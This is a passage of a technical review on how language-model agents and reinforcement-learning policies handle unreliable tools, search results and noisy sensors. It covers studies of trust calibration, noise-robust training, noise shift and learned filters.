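| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by a second model | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Newer and larger models did somewhat better but still made mistakes. In a smaller test of web search, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted about half of the wrong results.

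Adopting a wrong search result can be reasonable. With correct search results, six of the models were right 94% of the time, far more often than when they answered from memory. An agent that has only ever had a good search engine should usually believe its results, and will then be wrong on the rare occasion when the search engine fails.

Yang and colleagues also ran a fairer test of reliability weighting, in which they told the agent how good the source was. They attached reliability labels to the wrong search results and told six models to take the labels into account. The models adopted 73.7% of the results labelled 0.95 and 71.5% of those labelled 0.10. When the labels were "High" and "Low", the figures were 74.9% and 70.3%. The models favoured the results with higher labels, but if the number is read as the chance that a result is correct, the difference should have been far larger.

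How a result reached the model could matter much more. Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong calculations that came from a tool call, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs. The conditions also differed in other ways, such as whether the model could call the tool again, so the comparison doesn't isolate trust in tools. It does show that a model may accept a wrong number in one setting even if it can reject it in another.

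Failure to notice wrong calculations was not the main problem either. Probes of three models' internal activity distinguished wrong calculations from correct ones almost perfectly. One reasoning model, Qwen3-235B, mentioned a conflict in 96% of the runs where it went on to adopt a wrong calculation.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how a proposed answer changes what a model already believes. In their example, a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct answer is 127. If a source is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of $n$ wrong answers at random, Bayes' rule says that its report should shift the log-odds towards its answer by

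$$\log\frac{r}{1-r} + \log n$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $n = 100$, the shift is 4.6. Even a calculator that is wrong half the time should have a lot of influence, because it would rarely produce any particular wrong number by chance. It should have less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model. If the model's initial log-odds for 127 over 137 are 6, a calculator output of 137 should reduce them to 1.4, which still gives 127 a probability of 80% against 137.

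Under Bayes' rule, the model's initial preference keeps its full weight. Kawada and Kellis tested nine models on arithmetic and found that the preference kept only 0.20 to 0.65 of its original strength once a proposed answer arrived. At a weight of 0.4, the example becomes 2.4 − 4.6 = −2.2, and the probability of 127 drops to 10%. A model can therefore be too easily persuaded even if it judges the calculator's reliability correctly, because it underweights its initial preference.

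Models often used answers they had judged to be wrong. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93 to 100% of the time when asked to solve the problem.

More capable models don't reliably avoid this problem. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer wrong results, though not with every tool. But *When the Tool Decides* (2026), which gave agents a trained classifier as a tool, found that stronger models copied the classifier's output more completely, even when they had better alternatives.

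### Tools with a record of failure

In these experiments the agent had little chance to learn that a tool was bad, which should be easy after repeated failures. Suppose a tool works 95% of the time when it is sound and 20% of the time when it is broken, and an agent is 90% sure that it is sound. By Bayes' rule, the agent should be only 36% sure after one failure and about 3% sure after two in a row. An agent with a working alternative should therefore switch within a few attempts.

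Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested this with a scheduling assistant. The agent had three groups of tools that did the same job, but only one group worked at a time. The working group could change after turns 15, 40 and 65 of a 90-turn session. The tools' descriptions stayed the same and the agent received no warning, so it could detect a change only from whether its calls succeeded. The hardest change was to a group that had never worked before. The table shows what happened after such a change at turn 40:

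| Model | Share of calls to the working group | Turns that never tried it | Turns completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| mimo-v2.5 | 17% | 39% | 60% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 40% | 34% | 66% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 23% | 57% | 39% |
| gpt-5.5 | 25% | 13% | 87% |

Three of the four models used the working group for less than 33% of their calls, the share they would have reached by calling all three groups equally. The low share is weaker evidence against gpt-5.5, which often called several groups in the same turn. A turn counted as complete if one of them worked, so it had little reason to drop the broken tools. The turns in which a model never tried the working group are better evidence of a failure to adapt. Some models settled into a fixed routine and kept it for all 25 turns.

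An instruction to reuse the last successful tool and switch after a failure greatly helped two of the models. Ye calculated the share of calls that went to the working group of tools after each change, then multiplied these shares to score the session. The average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for gpt-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for deepseek-v4-pro. It rose only from 0.25 to 0.32 for gemini-3.5-flash-lite and hardly changed for mimo-v2.5. The stronger models could evidently use the record of failures, but did not do so fully until told to.

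These tools returned an error message when they failed. A tool that keeps returning believable but wrong answers is harder to detect. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that persistently misleading feedback could make agents do worse than they would with no feedback, which would not happen if they learned to ignore it.

Models can often identify a good source from its record when that is their task. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models had to pick the most reliable of four advisers based on past interactions. Most did so more than 90% of the time on one set of exam questions. On a harder set, two small Qwen models were right only 40 to 52.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Their accuracy rose steadily as they were trained on this task. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) argues that keeping a history is not enough alone, and gives agents a separate Bayesian memory of how reliable each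 adviser has been.

Chu and Huang (2026) report the most favourable result in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*. They wrote 324 scenarios in which an agent makes three decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a job, check the result or take over. The prompt states how the partner behaves and what each action costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of the scenarios, and the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

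Chu and Huang also compared pairs of histories to distinguish noticing evidence from acting on it well. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its decision in all 36 pairs, but it chose the best action in both histories in only 86.1% of the pairs. After a partner failed, for example, it bought a more expensive guarantee than the failure justified. Most models also paid for checks that cost more than they were worth. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by 0.046.

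A current model can weigh a partner's record almost perfectly when it knows the rules. Agents in ordinary use have to work out for themselves how often a tool fails and whether it will keep failing, and Ye's experiment suggests they do this much less well.

### Training with unreliable users and tools

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much imperfect conditions hurt agents' performance in general. They added noise to existing tests of customer service, food delivery, travel booking and search. Simulated users were vague or contradicted themselves, and tools failed or returned incomplete, false or irrelevant results. A language model generated the noise, using instructions optimised to mislead a strong agent while keeping each task solvable.

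Nearly all of the 24 models did worse with noise, and tool noise usually did more harm than user noise. On the customer-service test, GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.72 with noisy users and to 0.61 with noisy tools. But without a calculation of how well an ideal agent could do, we can't tell how much of the drop came from trusting the wrong results.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, tried to reduce the drop by training. Their method, NoisyAgent, uses reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on whether the agent completes the task. The agent attempts each task 64 times, at first with no added noise. When its success rate with a given type of noise comes within five percentage points of its success rate without noise, the program makes that noise more severe and adds it to more attempts, up to half of the total. The training algorithm compares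 noisy attempts only with other noisy attempts, and clean ones only with clean ones, so that the agent is not penalised just because it was given a harder version of the task.

Chen and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model and compared NoisyAgent with three ordinary methods, including GSPO, the one it builds on. Averaged over the six types of task in their results, the success rates were:

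| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary training (GSPO) | NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, noisy | 14.9% | 22.1% | 25.9% |
| 8 billion parameters, clean | 19.3% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| 32 billion parameters, noisy | 21.5% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| 32 billion parameters, clean | 28.7% | 35.9% | 37.7% |

Training with noise helped most in noisy conditions, but it also helped a little in clean ones. The test used much the same kinds of noise as the training, so the gains may be smaller for other kinds.

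The researchers then tested the smaller model on the food-delivery task with parts of the training method removed. With the full method, the model succeeded in 21.5% of noisy attempts. This fell to 20.0% when the training noise had constant difficulty, 16.0% when training had no noise, and 13.25% when every training attempt had noise, barely above the untrained model's 11.75%. Putting noise in every training attempt also reduced success on clean attempts from 22.25% to 14.75%. The mixture of clean and noisy attempts therefore mattered much more than the gradual increase in difficulty.

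These results show that the agents became more robust, but not that they learned to estimate reliability. An agent could improve by retrying a failed call, noticing that a list has been cut short or asking a vague user to explain, none of which requires estimating how often a tool is wrong. The noise affected randomly chosen tool results, and if no tool is consistently worse than another, an agent gains nothing from tracking each tool's reliability separately. It could still gain from working out whether the current attempt is noisy, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the agents did this.

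One change does fit greater caution. On a noisy retail task, the trained agent made 11.4 tool calls per attempt instead of 13.9, while in clean conditions it made 6.7 instead of 7.1. Fewer calls could mean that it trusted the tools less, or that it made fewer pointless repeat calls. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) found only a weak relationship between the number of calls and success with unreliable tools, and concluded that good agents recover by revising their reasoning, not by calling tools more often.

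Yang and colleagues rewarded three models for correct answers after both true and false search results, and directly measured how often the models adopted the false ones. The share of false results adopted fell from 83.1% to 80.6% for one model, but rose from 68.8% to 71.3% and from 67.2% to 68.1% for the others. If a false result looks just like a true one and the source has no track record, the agent can only compare the result with what it already knows, and rewarding correct answers can't teach it to use a reliability cue that isn't there. A training task could teach an agent to judge reliability by giving it two interchangeable tools, drawing a new error rate for each at the start of every episode, and letting it discover some of the errors before the reward depends on choosing between them.

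## Does the ability carry over to noise not met in training?

Most of the experiments so far tested agents on the same kinds of noise they had trained with. But in use, a sensor can go wrong in ways nobody simulated. A change in noise between training and use is called a noise shift. Theory does not determine how a network will respond to one, and how well it performs depends heavily on how the noise has changed.

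### Four ways for noise to change

The noise may be stronger than any met in training. Suppose the robot that tracks the trolley trained with a clean sensor ($r = 2$) and a dusty one ($r = 20$), and learned to tell them apart as well as an ideal agent would. If the noise variance then rises to 200, the robot should treat the sensor as dusty, because that is the closest condition it knows, and use a gain of about 0.2. Its error variance is then 24, compared with 14 for the correct gain of 0.07 and 31 for the best fixed gain for the training mix, 0.26. The ability therefore carries over in part. The robot's estimate of its own accuracy suffers more, because it calculates an error variance of 4 instead of 24, and its 95% intervals contain the true distance only 58% of the time.

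The shape of the error distribution may also change. Suppose one reading in ten is wild, with a variance of 182, and the rest are clean. The average variance is 20, as for the dusty sensor, and a robot with a gain of 0.2 still has an error variance of 4. If it could recognise and ignore the wild readings, its error variance would be about 1.1.

Errors can become correlated over time, for instance when a sensor drifts with temperature. If each of sensor B's errors has a correlation of 0.9 with the next, averaging nine readings reduces the error variance from 9 cm² to only 6.7 cm², compared with 1 cm² if the errors were independent. In the extreme case of a constant offset, every reading is wrong by the same amount, so averaging does not help.

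| Change in the noise | Do more readings help? | Effect on the innovations |
|---|---|---|
| More of the same noise | Yes | Larger for as long as the noise lasts |
| Different distribution | Yes, especially if the agent discounts outliers | A few very large ones |
| Correlation over time | Only a little | Similar to extra movement of the trolley |
| Constant offset | No | Unusual for a few steps, then normal |

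### Why an offset is the hardest to detect

Suppose the filter has settled at a gain of 0.5 when someone knocks the clean sensor, which reads 5 cm too high from then on. The next three innovations are, on average, 5 cm, 2.5 cm and 1.25 cm. After four readings, the filter has absorbed most of the offset into its distance estimate, which is now 4.7 cm too high, and the innovations are almost back to normal.

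If the trolley had really moved 5 cm, the innovations would have been exactly the same. A robot that has learned that the trolley rarely moves that far in one step could infer that the sensor is probably at fault, but its only evidence would be those few readings. If the sensor was already misaligned when the episode began, the robot wouldn't have those readings either.

A second sensor lets the robot detect a consistent disagreement. The random part of the difference between sensors A and B has a standard deviation of 3.2 cm, so sixteen pairs of readings are plenty to show that the average difference is about 5 cm rather than zero. But as with random noise, the robot cannot tell from the differences which sensor is wrong, so it needs a third source of information, such as a landmark or contact with the wall.

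Some systematic errors become visible when the agent moves. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time and has a correct camera image. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the image is mirrored, so it still sees "left" 70% of the time. Its first observations therefore don't reveal the change, but when it moves, the image moves the wrong way. This does not work for an offset in distance, because if the robot drives 10 cm towards the trolley, the reading falls by 10 cm with or without the offset. Movement reveals an offset only if the true value affects what happens next, as with a pole that appears upright but keeps falling to one side.

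### More noise than in training

Agents trained without noise can be very sensitive to it. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed results from Robust Gymnasium, a benchmark that disturbs simulated control tasks, for an agent that controlled HalfCheetah, a running figure with two legs. The agent had trained without noise using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

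| Noise added during the test | Standard deviation | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5,751 | – |
| In the observations | 0.10 | 901 | 84% |
| In the observations | 0.15 | 616 | 89% |
| In the actions | 0.10 | 3,790 | 34% |
| In the actions | 0.15 | 3,072 | 47% |

Noise in observations and noise in actions can be compared only loosely, because the same standard deviation can be a large disturbance in one and a small one in the other. There is also no ideal agent to compare against, so some of the loss may have been unavoidable. An agent trained without noise had no reason to learn to judge reliability, so these figures show how badly a policy can do without that ability, not whether the ability carries over.

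Agents trained at several noise levels are a better test of whether the ability carries over to new noise. The filter agents of Luis and colleagues still did best among the agents with memory when the noise exceeded their training range, and Orhan and Ma's network adjusted to combinations of gains that it had not met in training. In contrast, the steering agents of Zhang and colleagues, which had trained at constant noise, kept weighting their inputs as they had in training.

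### Gains that adapt better than confidence

The most detailed test is of a learned filter rather than a policy. *Recursive KalmanNet* (Mortada, Falcon and colleagues, 2025) keeps the structure of a Kalman filter but calculates the gain with a recurrent network. A second network helps to calculate the variance of the filter's error. Neither network receives the noise level. Their inputs include the squares of the innovation and of the difference between the last two readings, because a noise variance is an average of squares. The training loss uses the true state and penalises both inaccurate estimates and incorrect variances, so unlike an end-to-end policy, the filter is explicitly trained to estimate its uncertainty.

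In the first tests, the noise was a mixture in which 60% of readings had ten times the variance of the rest. The learned filter's squared error was up to about a quarter lower than that of a Kalman filter using the correct average variance, and the variances it reported matched its errors. But the learned filter had trained on the same mixture, so these tests show that it can learn an unusual distribution but don't show whether it can handle a new one.

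A follow-up by Falcon, Mortada and colleagues (2025), also titled *Recursive KalmanNet*, did change the noise. The filter had to track an object's position and velocity from position readings. During each test, the noise's standard deviation jumped from 0.35 to 1.75. One network had trained on this jump. Two others had trained only on sequences with constant noise, at either of two levels. The table gives the squared error five steps before and after the jump, and the ratio of actual to stated squared error, which is 1 for a calibrated filter and higher for an overconfident one.

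| Filter | Error before | Error after | Actual/stated before | Actual/stated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter, given the true noise | 0.04 | 0.11 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Kalman filter, noise assumed to be 1 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| Network trained on the jump | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Network trained on 0.6 and 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 1.65 |
| Network trained on 0.19 and 1.91 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 1.60 | 1.40 |

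Falcon and colleagues found that all the networks detected the jump and that their gains eventually came close to the optimal filter's. This is good evidence that a network can learn to infer a noise level from its history and then follow a change that never occurred in training.

Adapting takes time, however. Five steps after the jump, the two networks trained on constant noise were slightly less accurate than the Kalman filter that never adapts. The network trained on the jump did much better, but the jump came at the same step in every sequence, so the network may have learned when to expect it.

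The stated variances carried over less well. Before the jump, when the true noise was 0.35, the network whose lowest training level was 0.6 overestimated its error, while the one whose lowest level was 0.19 underestimated it. Each behaved as though the noise were at the nearest level it had trained on, as a Bayesian agent with that prior would, which may be why the stated variances were wrong. The gains could still be nearly right, because a small mistake in the gain hardly increases the error, whereas a mistake about the noise level directly changes the stated variance. An agent that only needs a good estimate may therefore cope with a noise shift that would mislead one that has to decide when to stop or how large a safety margin to leave.

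### Outliers, waves and offsets

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, compared several shapes of disturbance on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. They trained agents with four algorithms, including PPO, without any added disturbance and then altered the agents' observations. All four coped fairly well with independent random noise. An error that lasted only two time steps had little effect, even when it was very large. But shifting the readings by a constant amount for the rest of the episode reduced performance a lot, even when the shift was small. Errors that rose and fell in a repeating wave quickly reduced the average return to zero.

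This order fits the theory, since the agents could recover from errors that were brief or cancelled out but not from lasting ones. The comparison is only rough, because a wave and random noise of the same nominal size do not disturb the agent equally.

An experiment with a robot hand better tests whether an agent can stop trusting a bad input. In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent policies in simulation to join two objects held in the same hand, such as a marker and its cap. The policy receives the hand's joint angles and a camera-based estimate of the objects' positions. They added random errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm to these positions at every step during training. For comparison, they also trained a version without the object positions.

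If a policy could detect that the positions were useless and ignore them, it should do about as well as one that never had them. A policy that does worse is still acting on misleading information.

The policies did not fall below this minimum with random errors of 3 cm, three times the training level. On the syringe and bottle tasks, performance stayed above 60%. On the marker task, the reward fell from 1,280 to 964, compared with 338 for the version without positions. The policy acts 15 times a second, so averaging one second of readings from a stationary object would reduce a random error of 3 cm to about 0.8 cm.

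A constant offset of 3 cm, on top of the usual 1 cm of noise, did more damage. On the marker task, the reward fell to 671, still well above the minimum. On the syringe task, the policy did worse with larger offsets than the version without positions, so it had evidently not learned to ignore the camera, even though its joint angles contained enough information to do better. The marker result isn't evidence that the policy detected the offset, because an inaccurate position may be better than none on that task. Pei and colleagues suggest that the policy's resistance to random noise comes from its memory of past joint angles.

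Moving a camera also causes a systematic error, and methods that cope with other changes may not cope with this one. Wibowo and colleagues estimate that in one set of simulated hand tasks, the method PIE-G lost 81% of its success rate after a large change of camera view, and SGQN lost 43%. When the colours of the scene changed instead, PIE-G lost 30% and SGQN lost 64%. They argue that a claim of robustness should therefore specify which changes the researchers tested.

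### Adding noise to cancel an offset

Joshi, Kapur and Kandath (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty*, trained drones to fly around obstacles and get within 10 cm of a target, and added errors to the drone's reported position. Filtering helped against random errors but not against an offset. A policy trained without noise never reached the target once the offset was about 16 cm.

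Adding random noise to the offset made the policies more successful. On a real drone with an offset of 15 cm, two policies each failed all five attempts. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 80 cm, both policies succeeded every time. With a standard deviation of 130 cm, they succeeded in one of ten attempts combined.

An offset of 15 cm along both axes would make the drone aim for a point 21 cm from the target. Random noise makes it wander around that point, and it probably strays into the 10 cm circle by chance, so reaching the circle doesn't show that the policies had learned to correct the offset. Straying into the circle wouldn't help in a task where the drone had to stay at the target.

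### Does training with noise help?

The drone study supports adding small amounts of noise in training to help an agent cope with noise. Joshi and colleagues trained three policies, with random position errors of 0, 0.1 and 1 metre. In tests without noise, the success rates were about 60%, 72% and almost zero, respectively. With errors of 3 metres, the policy trained without noise always failed, while the one trained with 0.1 metres of noise succeeded 56% of the time, and about 70% with a filter. The policy trained with 1 metre of noise succeeded about half the time at moderate noise levels.

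So a little noise in training can help an agent handle much more of it. But each noise level apparently had only one training run. The policies also had no memory and received only the current distances to the target and the nearest obstacle, so they could not estimate how noisy their position data was. They may instead have learned to fly in many small movements, over which random errors cancel out.

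In other experiments, noise in training did harm. When Glossop and colleagues added random noise to the observations during training on the pole task, the average return fell almost to zero, even though agents trained without noise had coped fairly well with it. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem on harder tasks. They used soft actor-critic, another common algorithm, to train agents to control three simulated bodies. Even mild observation noise greatly reduced performance on two of them, a running four-legged robot and a walking humanoid.

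They suspected a loss of plasticity, the ability of a network to keep learning from new data. To measure it, they paused training at intervals and checked how much of its error on a small artificial task the network could remove in a fixed number of steps. On the four-legged robot, most runs that failed to beat random behaviour had lost nearly all their plasticity, and more noise made this more common. Restarting the networks from random parameters every 200,000 steps helped, and it helped more as the noise increased. In the worst case, the network's predictions of future reward grew without limit and training never recovered. On the easiest task, a two-legged runner, noise instead preserved plasticity.

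These failures have more to do with learning the task than with weighting inputs by reliability. An agent that performs badly after noisy training may have been unable to learn the task at all, so its score is weak evidence about the best policy for noisy sensors. The standard versions of both algorithms also have no memory, so noise in training makes learning harder while giving them little opportunity to learn how to weight their inputs.

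A well-known argument for training without noise, from *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2024), is weaker than it looks. Bono, Madan and colleagues built 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In several of them, agents trained without noise did better in a noisy version than agents trained in that version. This tended to happen when both kinds of agent had explored much the same situations and actions.

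But the noise was in the game's dynamics. A ghost might jump to a place it could not normally reach, yet the agent always saw the ghost's exact position. All the agent's inputs were reliable, so it had nothing to learn about how to weight them. The experiments also mostly used simple learners that store a separate value for each situation and action. They show that training with noisy dynamics can make an agent learn a task less well, but an agent that never encounters a faulty sensor cannot learn from reward how to respond to one.

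The evidence fits together best if an agent first needs enough clean experience to learn the task, and then needs varied noise and a memory to learn how reliable its inputs are. Consistent with this, language-model agents did better after training on a mixture of clean and noisy attempts than on noisy attempts alone. None of these studies took the same kind of agent with memory, trained separate copies on no noise, constant noise and varied noise, and then tested them all on an offset.

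### Learning to act on ignorance

Training cannot include every possible fault, so an alternative is to teach an agent to behave differently when it recognises that a situation is new. Ordinary training with memory does not do this. It leads towards a Bayes-optimal agent, which *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) describes as ambiguity-neutral, meaning that it acts in a new situation as if it knew the probabilities. A robot trained only with clean and dusty sensors will therefore be no more careful with a broken sensor than with a dusty one.

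Their method first trains an ensemble of agents on familiar situations, where the members should learn to agree. It then keeps the ensemble fixed and trains another policy, which takes as input the values the members assign to each action. This second stage includes some situations the ensemble has not met, so its members disagree and the new policy can learn from reward how to respond to the disagreement.

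Suppose three members value driving on at 9, 8 and −5, and all three value stopping at 2. The average for driving on is 4, so a policy that uses the average drives on. A policy that has learned to be cautious about disagreement might use the worst value, −5, and stop. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the method on basic decision problems, and the agents became sensitive to ambiguity.

What agents learn depends on the unfamiliar situations they meet in training. A policy becomes cautious if disagreement usually came before a bad outcome, and bold if it usually came before a good one. Designers must therefore choose unfamiliar situations whose consequences resemble those of faults they have not anticipated.

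The ensemble's members must also disagree with each other when something is wrong. They may not if an offset produces ordinary-looking readings, and disagreement between two robot policies was only a weak sign of a 3 cm error in the reported hand position. Giving the final policy the observations as well would let it respond differently in different contexts, but it might then learn to ignore the ensemble, which would be no help in a truly new situation.

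### Repairing the weights during use

Another remedy for a fixed weighting is to continue training the agent while it works, but a robot in use usually has no correct answers to learn from. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses the agreement of an ensemble in place of correct answers.

Each member is a recurrent network that sees only a random selection of the sensors, so a single bad sensor misleads some members and not others. Each proposes an action and a variance for it. The ensemble combines the proposals one by one with a Kalman gain, so that members with a low variance have more influence. After every step, a training rule moves each member's proposal towards the combined action. A member with variance $\sigma_n^2$ receives an update in proportion to

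$$1 - \left(\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2 + \sigma_n^2}\right)^2$$

where $\bar\sigma^2$ is the variance of the combined action. If that is 1, a member with a variance of 1 has a factor of 0.75 and one with a variance of 3 has a factor of 0.94, so less confident members change more.

The main test added a constant offset to one joint-angle reading of a simulated four-legged robot. The robot could not walk with the updates switched off, however many sensors each ensemble member saw. With the updates, ensembles whose members saw 50% or 70% of the readings recovered almost fully over 100 episodes, but an ensemble whose members saw all of them did not recover. The method also restored some performance when a sensor failed completely, and it helped a simulated runner travel further before falling as the noise in two of its readings gradually increased.

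The results confirm that an agent can overcome an offset if enough of its other inputs are sound. The members' stated variances were not enough to solve the problem, since the ensemble already gave less confident members less influence and still failed until it could change its weights. Lemmel and colleagues expect misled members to report a high variance, but nothing in the members' training guarantees this, and Recursive KalmanNet's stated variances did not carry over well to new noise.

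All the tests were in simulation, and the researchers have not tried simultaneous faults of different types in several sensors. If each of ten members receives data from half of the sensors, on average about five will avoid a given bad sensor, but only 2.5 will avoid two bad sensors and 0.6 will avoid four. The combined action may then be wrong, and the updates would train the members that were still right to make the same mistake. The robot receives no reward or correct action during use, so it has no independent way to detect this.
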